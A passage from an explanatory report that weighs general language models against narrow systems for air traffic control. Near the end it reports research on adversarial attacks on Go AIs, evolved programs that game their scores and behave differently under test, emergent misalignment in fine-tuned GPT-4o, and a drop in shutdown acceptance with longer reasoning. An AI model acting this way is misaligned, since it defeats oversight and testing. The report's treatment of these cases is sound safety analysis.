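A US gallon of jet fuel releases about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat. The language model's reasoning for the whole country for a day would use as much energy as about 220 gallons contain. A Boeing 737 burns roughly 800 gallons an hour in cruising flight, so this is about a quarter of an hour's fuel for one aircraft. Generating the electricity would take more fuel than that, because power stations typically turn less than half of their fuel's heat into electricity. At 40% efficiency, the reasoning would take the equivalent of about 550 gallons, or 40 minutes of one aircraft's flight.

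The model would use 195 Wh per flight, the energy in little more than a tablespoon of jet fuel. If the extra reasoning shortened a 737's flight by one second, it would save more than ten times the energy it used, even after allowing for power station losses. Planning software may well save much more than that. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the FAA expects SMART, a planning tool it began using around Washington in September 2026, to reduce wasted fuel.

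Even a very wasteful design would use little energy by aviation's standards. The FAA says 5,500 aircraft are in the sky at peak times. If there were always that many, and a model reasoned at length about each one every six seconds, it would handle 79 million queries and use about 309 megawatt-hours a day, roughly half the daily use of a single 30-megawatt data centre.

The price of using the model is a bigger obstacle than the electricity. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of about $50 per million tokens written, a 5,000-token decision would cost 25 cents. Fifty decisions per flight would cost $12.50, or about $200 million a year for the 16.2 million flights that the FAA handles, excluding the tokens the model reads. The electricity would cost about 2 cents per flight at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An air traffic authority could afford the model if its reasoning prevented accidents or delays,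 but the expense would be hard to justify for arithmetic.

Energy use is a weak argument against general models for ground-based control. It matters more on board a small drone, which can't carry a 7-kilowatt server and may not have a reliable connection to one.

### Response times

The time a model takes to answer is a more serious problem. British radar gives controllers new positions every six seconds, and Mallard's design repeats its whole cycle every few seconds. The table compares these intervals with the time different systems need. The last two rows are calculations, not measurements.

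| System | Time |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu network on a desktop computer | 1.6 microseconds on average |
| Learned program for resolving conflicts | 8.3 milliseconds |
| Small language model, tuned for flight commands | 95–144 milliseconds |
| The same language model before tuning | 1.7–2.5 seconds |
| Language models giving short radio replies | 0.26–1.74 seconds |
| Project Bluebird's simulator, one hour of one sector | 72 seconds |
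| Reasoning model writing 5,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second | 50 seconds |

The first figure comes from Boniol and colleagues. The learned program is from *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025), in which a network builds up each decision by repeated refinement. The refinement makes it slower than simpler learned programs, but it is still hundreds of times faster than the control loop. *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026) gives the times for the small, 3-billion-parameter language model on tasks such as following a direction and keeping a set distance. The radio reply times are from the trial by Ghazanfari and colleagues, and the range covers the median times of the nine models.

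Language models that answer briefly can therefore keep up with radar updates, and speed did not limit the models in the radio trial. Long reasoning is too slow for the loop, because the radar would update eight times before the answer was ready.

Whether 50 seconds is too long depends on the conflict. In that time, an aircraft overtaking another by 60 knots gains less than a mile, while two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots each get 12.5 miles closer. A warning 20 minutes ahead would leave plenty of time in either case. A last-resort alarm on the ground would leave very little, because the controller and pilot also need time to speak and act. In cockpit collision avoidance, the answer would come too late.

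A slow answer is also based on aircraft positions that are out of date when it arrives. Other software would have to monitor the sector in the meantime, then test the plan against the new positions before anyone acted on it. The Bluebird simulator takes 72 seconds to simulate one hour, so the test could take longer than the reasoning unless the software simulated a shorter period or ran faster.

The longest wait may matter more than the average one. Mallard's search can go only three remedies deep and each list is finite, so engineers can calculate the greatest number of simulations it could need and buy enough computing power to finish them in time. A reasoning model's answers vary much more in length. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model wrote 14,187 tokens for one mathematics question, which would take nearly two and a half minutes at 100 tokens a second. Capping the number of tokens would limit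 the wait, but wouldn't guarantee a plan.

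## Whether more reasoning helps or harms routine work

A controller might accept a wait of nearly a minute if it produced a better answer. Longer reasoning generally improves a model's results on difficult problems, but it could worsen results on easy ones.

Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never notices its errors, it will complete 10 steps correctly 99% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A longer answer also leaves more room to bring in irrelevant details or replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. In air traffic control, the situation also changes while the model is still writing. But extra steps can catch mistakes that a quick answer would include, so it takes experiments to find out which effect is larger.

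### Wasted steps on easy questions

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024), an early study of "overthinking", found that reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to add 2 and 3. In one reply, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer after 39 tokens but used 901 in total, solving the problem 13 times. After its first answer, it checked the sum by subtraction, converted it into binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic would change the result.

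The researchers also tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems. When a reply contained the right answer anywhere, its first solution was right more than 92% of the time. Both models wrote slightly more separate solutions for the easiest set than for the hardest. The table compares R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, a conventional model.

| Problems | Llama: accuracy | Llama: tokens | R1: accuracy | R1: tokens |
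|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary-school word problems (ASDIV) | 95.6% | 166 | 97.1% | 845 |
| Harder school word problems (GSM8K) | 92.6% | 220 | 96.4% | 1,056 |
| High-school competition problems (MATH500) | 75.4% | 553 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

R1 used about five times as many tokens as Llama on every set. It scored 21 points higher on the competition problems, but only 1.5 points higher on the easiest ones. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than their reasoning, but it suggests that overthinking on ordinary school problems wastes computation without lowering accuracy.

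Training can remove much of the waste. Chen and colleagues had QwQ answer each training problem ten times, discarded the wrong answers and cut redundant solutions from the rest. They then trained the model to prefer the shorter versions to its longest answers. On the competition problems, it used 48.6% fewer tokens and was just as accurate.

### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Overthinking can reduce accuracy as well as waste tokens. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. In some runs, the researchers set a budget for the reasoning. In others, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared those reached through shorter and longer reasoning.

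In one task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given up to five irrelevant statements about matters such as probability, and asked how many fruits it has. The correct answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

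R1's performance fell only when the model chose how long to reason. Confusion may therefore have caused the longer reasoning, rather than the reverse, so the figures probably overstate the harm done by the reasoning itself. Opus 4's decline is better evidence because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

Another version made trivial questions look like famous paradoxes. One question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models matched this to the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution. But o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise. A model could make the same mistake with a conflict between aircraft that looked like a well-known problem but had a much simpler solution.

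Extra reasoning also led models to replace a sensible assumption with a merely plausible one. Gema and colleagues asked them to predict the grades of 500 students from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on it, but with longer reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing the models examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected the problem. Routine jobs produce plenty of past cases, so operators could often use the same remedy.

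Gema and colleagues set out to find failures, and the same models showed no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that extra reasoning can make a model get an easy question wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. The risk may be greater in air traffic control than in school arithmetic, because most of the traffic on a controller's screen is irrelevant to any one conflict.

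Reasoning length can affect the results of safety tests too. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 how it felt about being switched off, the share of answers in which it accepted this fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%. An operator should therefore test a model at every reasoning length it will use in deployment.

### Easy, moderate and hard puzzles

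In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied difficulty more systematically, using puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

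The researchers, who worked at Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. They found three ranges of difficulty:

- **Easy puzzles:** the models without reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens.
- **Moderate puzzles:** the reasoning models did better.
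- **Hard puzzles:** both kinds of model failed almost every time.

The written reasoning fits this pattern. With up to four disks, the solutions Claude considered early were right more often than the later ones. With five to seven disks, the later ones were slightly better. With eight or more, almost none were right. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model also began to write less, although it had plenty of tokens left.

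Most of the published criticism concerns the hard puzzles. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The puzzles require pairs of people to cross a river in a boat that holds three, under rules about who may be left with whom, and this is impossible with six or more pairs. The graders counted every failure against the models, including failures on the impossible puzzles.

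Lawsen also argued that models could find long solutions but failed to write them out. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for at most 12 disks. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because most models failed before nine disks, but Lawsen suggests that they cut their answers short well before reaching it. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Listing the moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

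A replication partly supported both sides. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, but it solved river crossings with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed. Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps without a mistake, enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks.

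The collapse on hard puzzles was therefore not a permanent limit, and AI agents have since proved much harder results about the equations of fluid flow. But none of these objections applies to the easy puzzles, where reasoning helped little or not at all.

When Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a correct procedure for the harder puzzles and asked them only to follow it, the models failed at about the same point as they had without it. This result also matters for routine work. Lawsen's trial suggests that it is better to have the model write a program once and let ordinary software carry out the steps.

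### Letting a model choose its effort

If easy questions need little reasoning and hard ones need a lot, the amount of reasoning should vary with the question. An operator can set the kind of budget that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes, or the model can adjust its own effort to the difficulty of the task, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls internal scaling.

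*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) shows why a single setting doesn't suit every question. It has one set of easy questions and one set of hard ones. Models that did no separate reasoning got between 81% and 97% of the easy questions right, but only between 3.5% and 32% of the hard ones. The overall score is

F = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is accuracy on the easy questions, marked down for unnecessary reasoning, and b is accuracy on the hard ones. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4 on the easy questions and 32.1 on the hard ones, so its overall score was only 48.3. A model that reasoned at length about everything would lose marks on the easy questions instead.

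Early reasoning models were poor at matching their effort to the difficulty of a problem. They reasoned too long about easy questions, and *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) extends the study of this problem beyond mathematics and science. On hard questions, they abandoned promising approaches too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 often did this on difficult mathematics problems, and that they switched approach more often in incorrect answers than in correct ones.

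Letting these models choose how long to reason could even make them less accurate. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy fell more clearly with longer reasoning when models set their own length than when the researchers set a budget. In the shortest answers, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried one hypothesis after another and doubted sound deductions. Again, some of those answers may have been long because the model was already struggling.

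Newer models show signs of improvement. On the theoretical physics problems, for example, GPT-6 Astra did much better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with far fewer tokens. But those problems were hard, and a model that reasons efficiently about physics may still overthink a simple request. The experiments that measured harm on easy tasks used models from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show how much of the problem remains. An operator would have to test a current model on the routine cases it will actually handle, with reasoning on and off.

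### Sounding right and deciding wrongly

The radio trial by Ghazanfari and colleagues tested quick answers from nine language models playing the controller for one light aircraft. The researchers limited each reply to 256 tokens and told the models to give only the words a controller would say. They did not vary how much the models reasoned, so the trial can't show whether more reasoning would have helped.

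The main automatic measure was ROUGE-L, which compares a reply with what the real controller said. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. If that series has L words and the two messages have m and n words, the score is 2L / (m + n), which equals 1 when the messages are identical.

Near the end of the flight, the pilot told the tower at Palo Alto that he wanted to land and stop. The real controller used 20 words to acknowledge this and describe the traffic ahead. Gemma-2-9B generated "Cessna 715 Mike Tango, taxi to the run-up via zulu", an instruction for an aircraft on the ground. Counting "run-up" as two words, this reply has 11 words, and six of them match the controller's in order: the four words of the callsign, "to" and "the". So the score is 2 × 6 / (11 + 20) = 0.39.

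The highest average score in the trial was 0.31, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a transcript of another flight as an example and the real controller's earlier replies in its history. An unsafe instruction therefore scored higher than the best system's average. The measure ranked whole models in nearly the same order as the AI judge did, but it was much less reliable for single replies, partly because a controller can word a correct instruction in several ways.

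The judge's marks for content are more informative. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, averaged 4.24 out of 5 for callsigns but 2.86 for giving the right instruction. Including the example transcript made eight of the nine models' replies more like a real controller's but did not clearly improve the judge's marks. With the example included, the strictest prompt averaged 0.159 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.244 for the lightest. Under the strictest prompt, each "Roger" made another more likely.

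Mistakes could accumulate in the same way within a long chain of reasoning, since a model builds each step on what it has already written. But the trial covered a single flight, in which the pilot followed a fixed script and never questioned a bad instruction, and developers have since released stronger models.

### Training instead of deliberation

The drone study, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, reports a large improvement without long reasoning. The researchers simulated deliveries over Frisco, Texas, and used hand-written rules to label more than 38,000 situations with one of the three actions of accelerate, hold or decelerate. They then trained Qwen-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, to choose the same actions in replies of at most 10 tokens.

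On new situations, the trained model's answers matched the rules 88% of the time. The untrained model's matched 27% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The 10-token limit may have cut off the untrained model's reasoning before it reached an answer, and any response that named none of the three actions counted as wrong. A second method, which rewarded the better of several sampled answers, reached 53%.

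The researchers then put the models in control of ten drones in each of three traffic scenarios, alongside other drones that followed the rules. Training on the labelled examples reduced near-collisions from 3.5 to 1.0 per run in the first scenario, from 3.4 to 1.9 in the second and from 4.0 to 1.9 in the third. The share of the model's drones that finished without a near-collision rose from 12% to 77%, from 20% to 62% and from 5% to 52%, respectively.

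These are big gains, but one near-collision per run is still far too many for real traffic. The study also doesn't report how the drones would have performed if the rules had controlled all of them. So it shows that training can make a language model much better at a narrow job, but not that the model is a better choice than the simple program it learned from.

Long reasoning would have been difficult to fit into the time available. The original model took about 0.2 seconds to write a short reply for one drone, and the time grew in proportion to the reply's length and the number of drones. If 10 tokens take 0.2 seconds, 1,000 tokens take about 20 seconds. The faster drones in the simulation could fly about 900 metres in that time, nearly the full 1,000-metre range of their sensors.

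### When deliberation pays

Longer reasoning is more useful for air traffic tasks that people can do in advance. In *AirTrafficGen*, Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025) had language models design practice traffic for controllers. In one test, a model had to choose routes, speeds and entry times that kept all aircraft at least 20 nautical miles apart, assuming they all flew at the same height. A program then simulated the flights and counted the pairs that came too close. The table gives the average number of these pairs across ten invented sectors.

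| Model | 4 aircraft | 10 aircraft | 20 aircraft | 30 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.4 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4.1 (not a reasoning model) | 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 16.0 |
| Mistral Small (not a reasoning model) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four aircraft, GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-5, so extra reasoning had nothing to improve. With 30 aircraft, GPT-4.1 left 16 pairs of aircraft too close together and GPT-5 left none. Reasoning isn't the only difference between the models, and Mistral Small, without reasoning, beat DeepSeek-R1 on the largest problems. GPT-5 did no better on its high reasoning setting than on its low one, which suggests even a hard task may need only moderate reasoning.

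This task also has an answer that software can check. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one of the 30-aircraft problems, the researchers told it which pairs were too close, and it corrected the plan. Without such a check, a long, confident explanation may hide a mistake, and more reasoning may only add to it.

Checking matters even more when hard cases are rare. Suppose a centre handles 10,000 cases, of which 100 are hard, and long reasoning raises the success rate on the hard cases from 10% to 90% but lowers it on the easy ones by one percentage point. The centre then solves 80 more hard cases but fails 99 more easy ones. If the loss on easy cases is only a tenth of a point, it fails about 10 more of them, and using long reasoning on every case solves about 70 more cases overall. A reliable check could catch the new failures in either case, though it would add some delay, and the centre could avoid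 most of them by reserving long reasoning for cases that a quick method can't solve.

Flow managers planning for the next day have time for the reasoning, the check and a second attempt. Tactical controllers sometimes do too, but a quick program can find a standard remedy for most of their conflicts.

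## Whether narrow systems are more predictable

A quick program that works through a list of standard remedies seems more predictable than a model that reasons at length about each conflict, but people use "predictable" for at least three properties. A system is repeatable if it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Its output is bounded if people know in advance everything it could produce. It is reliable on new inputs if it behaves well in situations its developers never tried.

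A system can have one of these properties without the others. A program that picks one of five turns at random has bounded output but is neither repeatable nor reliable. A table of fixed answers is repeatable even if half the answers are wrong.

### Repeatability and bounded output

Repeatability has little to do with how narrow a system is. A network whose parameters no longer change does the same arithmetic every time, whether it steers a drone or writes poems. A language model's answers vary mainly because the software picks tokens partly at random, and an operator can make it always pick the most likely token instead. Small differences may remain, because processors round their results and may add numbers in a different order when the batch of requests changes. If that changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too.

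Small networks have rounding errors as well. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a contest between programs that prove or disprove statements about networks. The organisers had to run every disputed case on one fixed version of the software, because a case very close to a boundary could give a different result on another version.

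Narrowness makes a system most predictable when it limits the possible outputs. ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, can give only five advisories. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write (10⁵)²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different 20-token messages. Testers can't check every message, and a sample of a few thousand would miss nearly all of them. An operator can also limit a general model's output, without making the model itself narrow, by adding software that rejects anything that isn't on a list of allowed instructions.

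A system with a bounded output can still choose the wrong item on the list. The bound also applies to only one step at a time. Ten advisories in a row, with five options each, allow 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, sequences, and the aircraft may end up somewhere different after each one.

### Proving how a network will behave

Reliability on new inputs is harder to establish, but a narrow range of inputs makes it much easier. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so engineers can test it on a grid that spans all of them, which is impossible for a model that accepts any text. Dividing each input into 100 steps gives 100⁵, or 10 billion, situations. Running one network on all of them takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, only slightly more than a language model with 100 billion active parameters needs for a single 1,000-token answer.

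A network tested on a dense grid of inputs might still give a bad advisory between two grid points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by proving statements about every input in a given range. The method depends on the simple way these networks calculate. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x, then passes on x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once it is clear which units are on (passing on x) and which are off (passing on 0), the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve quickly with a standard procedure called the simplex method.

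To prove a property, the program looks for a counterexample, an input in the range for which the network breaks the property. If it can show that there isn't one, the property holds for the whole range. Take a network with one input x, two units and the output

max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

Suppose somebody wants to prove that inputs between −1 and 1 never produce an output above 1. If only the first unit is on, the output is x, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, the output is also x, which is negative. The only other case is x = 0, where the output is 0. The output is never above 1 in any of these cases, so the property holds.

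An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, each of which can be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It treats the values before and after each max as separate variables and lets them be inconsistent while it searches for numbers that satisfy all the other equations, then repairs the inconsistencies. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after repairing that unit five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

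One property they proved is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and the two aircraft's movements meet stated conditions. It held for all 42 networks they tested it on, and the proofs took nearly eight hours in total. Proving another property, about distant, slower aircraft, took more than four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more.

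The method also found a mistake in one network. When the vertical gap is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something else, contradicting the table it was trained to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

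Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every x′ with

|xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ δ for each input i.

At one of the points they tested, researchers found that a change of at most 0.05 on the network's scale could alter the advisory, and they proved that no change of 0.025 or less could. A designer could compare that margin with the errors of the aircraft's sensors.

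These proofs cover the advisories, not what happens to the aircraft afterwards. A network that never issues "clear of conflict" to an aircraft heading for a collision could still advise it to turn the wrong way. People also have to choose the right properties to prove. The researchers expected "clear of conflict" never to be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft was distant and slow, but they found counterexamples in 35 networks. They then decided this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

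### What the proofs can cover in 2026

Proofs about ACAS Xu have become much faster. In the 2026 competition, 13 tools had up to 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the networks. Three tools answered every question, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The overall winner often needed about two seconds per question. Many of the 47 failures probably come from the same property whose failure in 2017 was acceptable.

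The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty depends on both the size of the network and the range of inputs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that formal proofs are impractical for networks with more than a few thousand units, which is too pessimistic as a limit on size alone. The largest network in the competition, which recognises objects in pictures, has 138 million parameters, and the winner answered all 18 questions about it. But those questions were about altered versions of particular pictures, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of encounters.

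These methods are still far from being able to handle language models. Language models use a design called the transformer, and the competition included two small image-recognition transformers, with two and three layers. The overall winner proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool reported proofs of all 200, but Ladner and colleagues explain that this set is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples.

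The proving tools make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the worst tool gave 955. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. A regulator would also need such proofs, or at least agreement between independent tools.

*Bounding the Black Box* points out that a proof also requires access to the network's parameters. An air traffic control centre that rents a general model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, so it could not attempt a proof even if one were mathematically possible.

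Narrow networks can fail these tests badly. Two networks in the competition sort sentences into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Networks like these could screen what reaches a larger model. For each of 1,080 sentences, the tools had to establish whether the network would answer correctly everywhere in a region that contained several rewordings. This was true for only 418, even though the networks had been trained for robustness. Some points in each region don't correspond to any real sentence, so the figure exaggerates the problem. Still, a small network with just two possible outputs can be hard to trust on inputs as varied as language.

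### What aviation regulators ask for

Regulators can't demand a complete proof for every system, so they ask for several kinds of evidence. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Developers must state the conditions in which they intend the system to work, show that their training data represent those conditions, test the system in normal, abnormal and borderline cases, and watch for changes after it enters service.

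EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship to the people who use them. Level 0 systems gather or analyse information but take no part in decisions, and Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems can decide or act on their own under human oversight, while Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Agent Mallard, the prototype controller, would probably be at Level 1 if it only suggested instructions and at Level 3 if it sent them to aircraft without human supervision. EASA would expect more evidence at Level 3 because people would rely on the system more.

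That principle could allow inventive software. EASA suggests that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

Most of this is still under development. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September paper lists the first proposal but not the second. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its technical guidance for a ten-week consultation. According to EASA, the new issue explores Level 3 and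 adds reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and symbolic AI, in which programs apply expert knowledge written as explicit rules and facts.

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is also writing a technical standard for equipment on aircraft and on the ground, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. An older version of the committee's page on EUROCAE's site gave a publication target of December 2025. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' slides for a meeting with the FAA, gave a target of June 2026. By late October 2026, the current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

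The first issue is deliberately limited to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, which rules out a controller that keeps learning from live traffic. It also excludes the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. A network trained to reproduce a table, like those in ACAS Xu, is the kind of model the standard is meant for, although the safety level of collision avoidance may put it out of scope. A supplementary report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

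The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly separates "learned" AI, whose training is over, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Engineers can test a learned system before it enters service and test each update as a new version. A learning system may change after it is tested, so it needs checks throughout its operation. The roadmap does not set certification requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

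The fixed models in the draft standard are about as repeatable as other software, so EUROCAE's description of AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" is misleading for them. But nobody can work out how they will behave on new inputs by reading 13,000 weights.

### Superhuman programs that lose to simple tricks

Programs that play the board game Go show how unreliable a narrow system can be on new inputs. A Go program has one task, a fixed set of rules, and at most 362 options on any turn (361 points on the board, plus passing). KataGo, one of the strongest, learned from a huge number of games against itself and plays far better than any human.

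Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against versions of KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a group of the opposing program's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the ring. A strong amateur on the research team learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs.

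Ordinary testing would hardly ever have found this weakness. If a system fails with probability p in each independent test, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that p is below roughly 3/n. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. A system that passed all of them would probably have a failure rate below two in a million. But this bound holds only if situations arise as often in real use as in the tests. The positions that made KataGo lose were very rare in normal play, but the attacker produced them in almost every game.

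Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with a different design. These defenses protected KataGo from some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every version, mostly with variations of the same ring.

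Pilots don't usually try to defeat the controller, so the danger in everyday traffic is lower than the Go results suggest. The results matter more if somebody sends false position signals, or if a rare combination of traffic happens to trigger a similar failure. They also show that excellent average performance on a narrow task isn't evidence of good performance in the worst case.

### Searches that find the wrong solution

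KataGo missed something that people found obvious, but narrow systems can also fail by finding a solution that people overlooked. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected dozens of cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. These cases involved evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly make random changes to a set of candidate solutions and keep those with the best scores.

In one case, a program had to find a way of braking planes with as little force as possible as they landed on an aircraft carrier. It soon found solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force that would have destroyed a real plane, but the number was too big for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero.

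Another experimenter wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself too quickly. The organisms evolved not to copy themselves at all under the test conditions, then went back to copying quickly in the main environment. A regulator who always tests a system in the same simulator could be misled in the same way.

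Both programs were very narrow, but their solutions surprised people because the search tried an enormous number of possibilities and kept whatever scored well. Agent Mallard limits such surprises by choosing from a list of standard remedies. If it could invent its own, it might exploit errors in how its simulator models wind or radio delays and produce a plan that looked perfect in simulation but failed when a real aircraft flew it.

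### Narrow training with broad effects

Many narrow systems now begin as general models, which developers then train further on one task. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that this training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, which developers may not expect. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, and it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some of these answers said that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions.

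Training on the same code did not have this effect when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. One explanation is that, with the original requests, the model learned something general about what sort of assistant would secretly write bad code, and applied it to other subjects.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in other models, including one with only half a billion parameters, by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A small model can therefore have this problem too, if it started with broad training on language. More encouragingly, OpenAI's researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change.

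These experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they don't show that training a model on correct clearances would make it hostile. But they do show that a developer can't assume training a general model on one task leaves its other behavior unchanged. A developer who tests only the clearances would miss a change in how the model answers a controller's question or explains a delay. Software that accepts only listed instructions would block most of the unrelated effects, but it wouldn't prevent the model from making a harmful choice among those instructions.

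### Creativity and control

The carrier landing program met its fixed goal in a way nobody wanted. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that programs that search without a fixed goal are even harder to control. In a directed search, designers turn what they want into a score, and the search maximises it. In an open-ended search, they set up conditions, such as competition between programs, that they hope will lead to something useful, and see what emerges.

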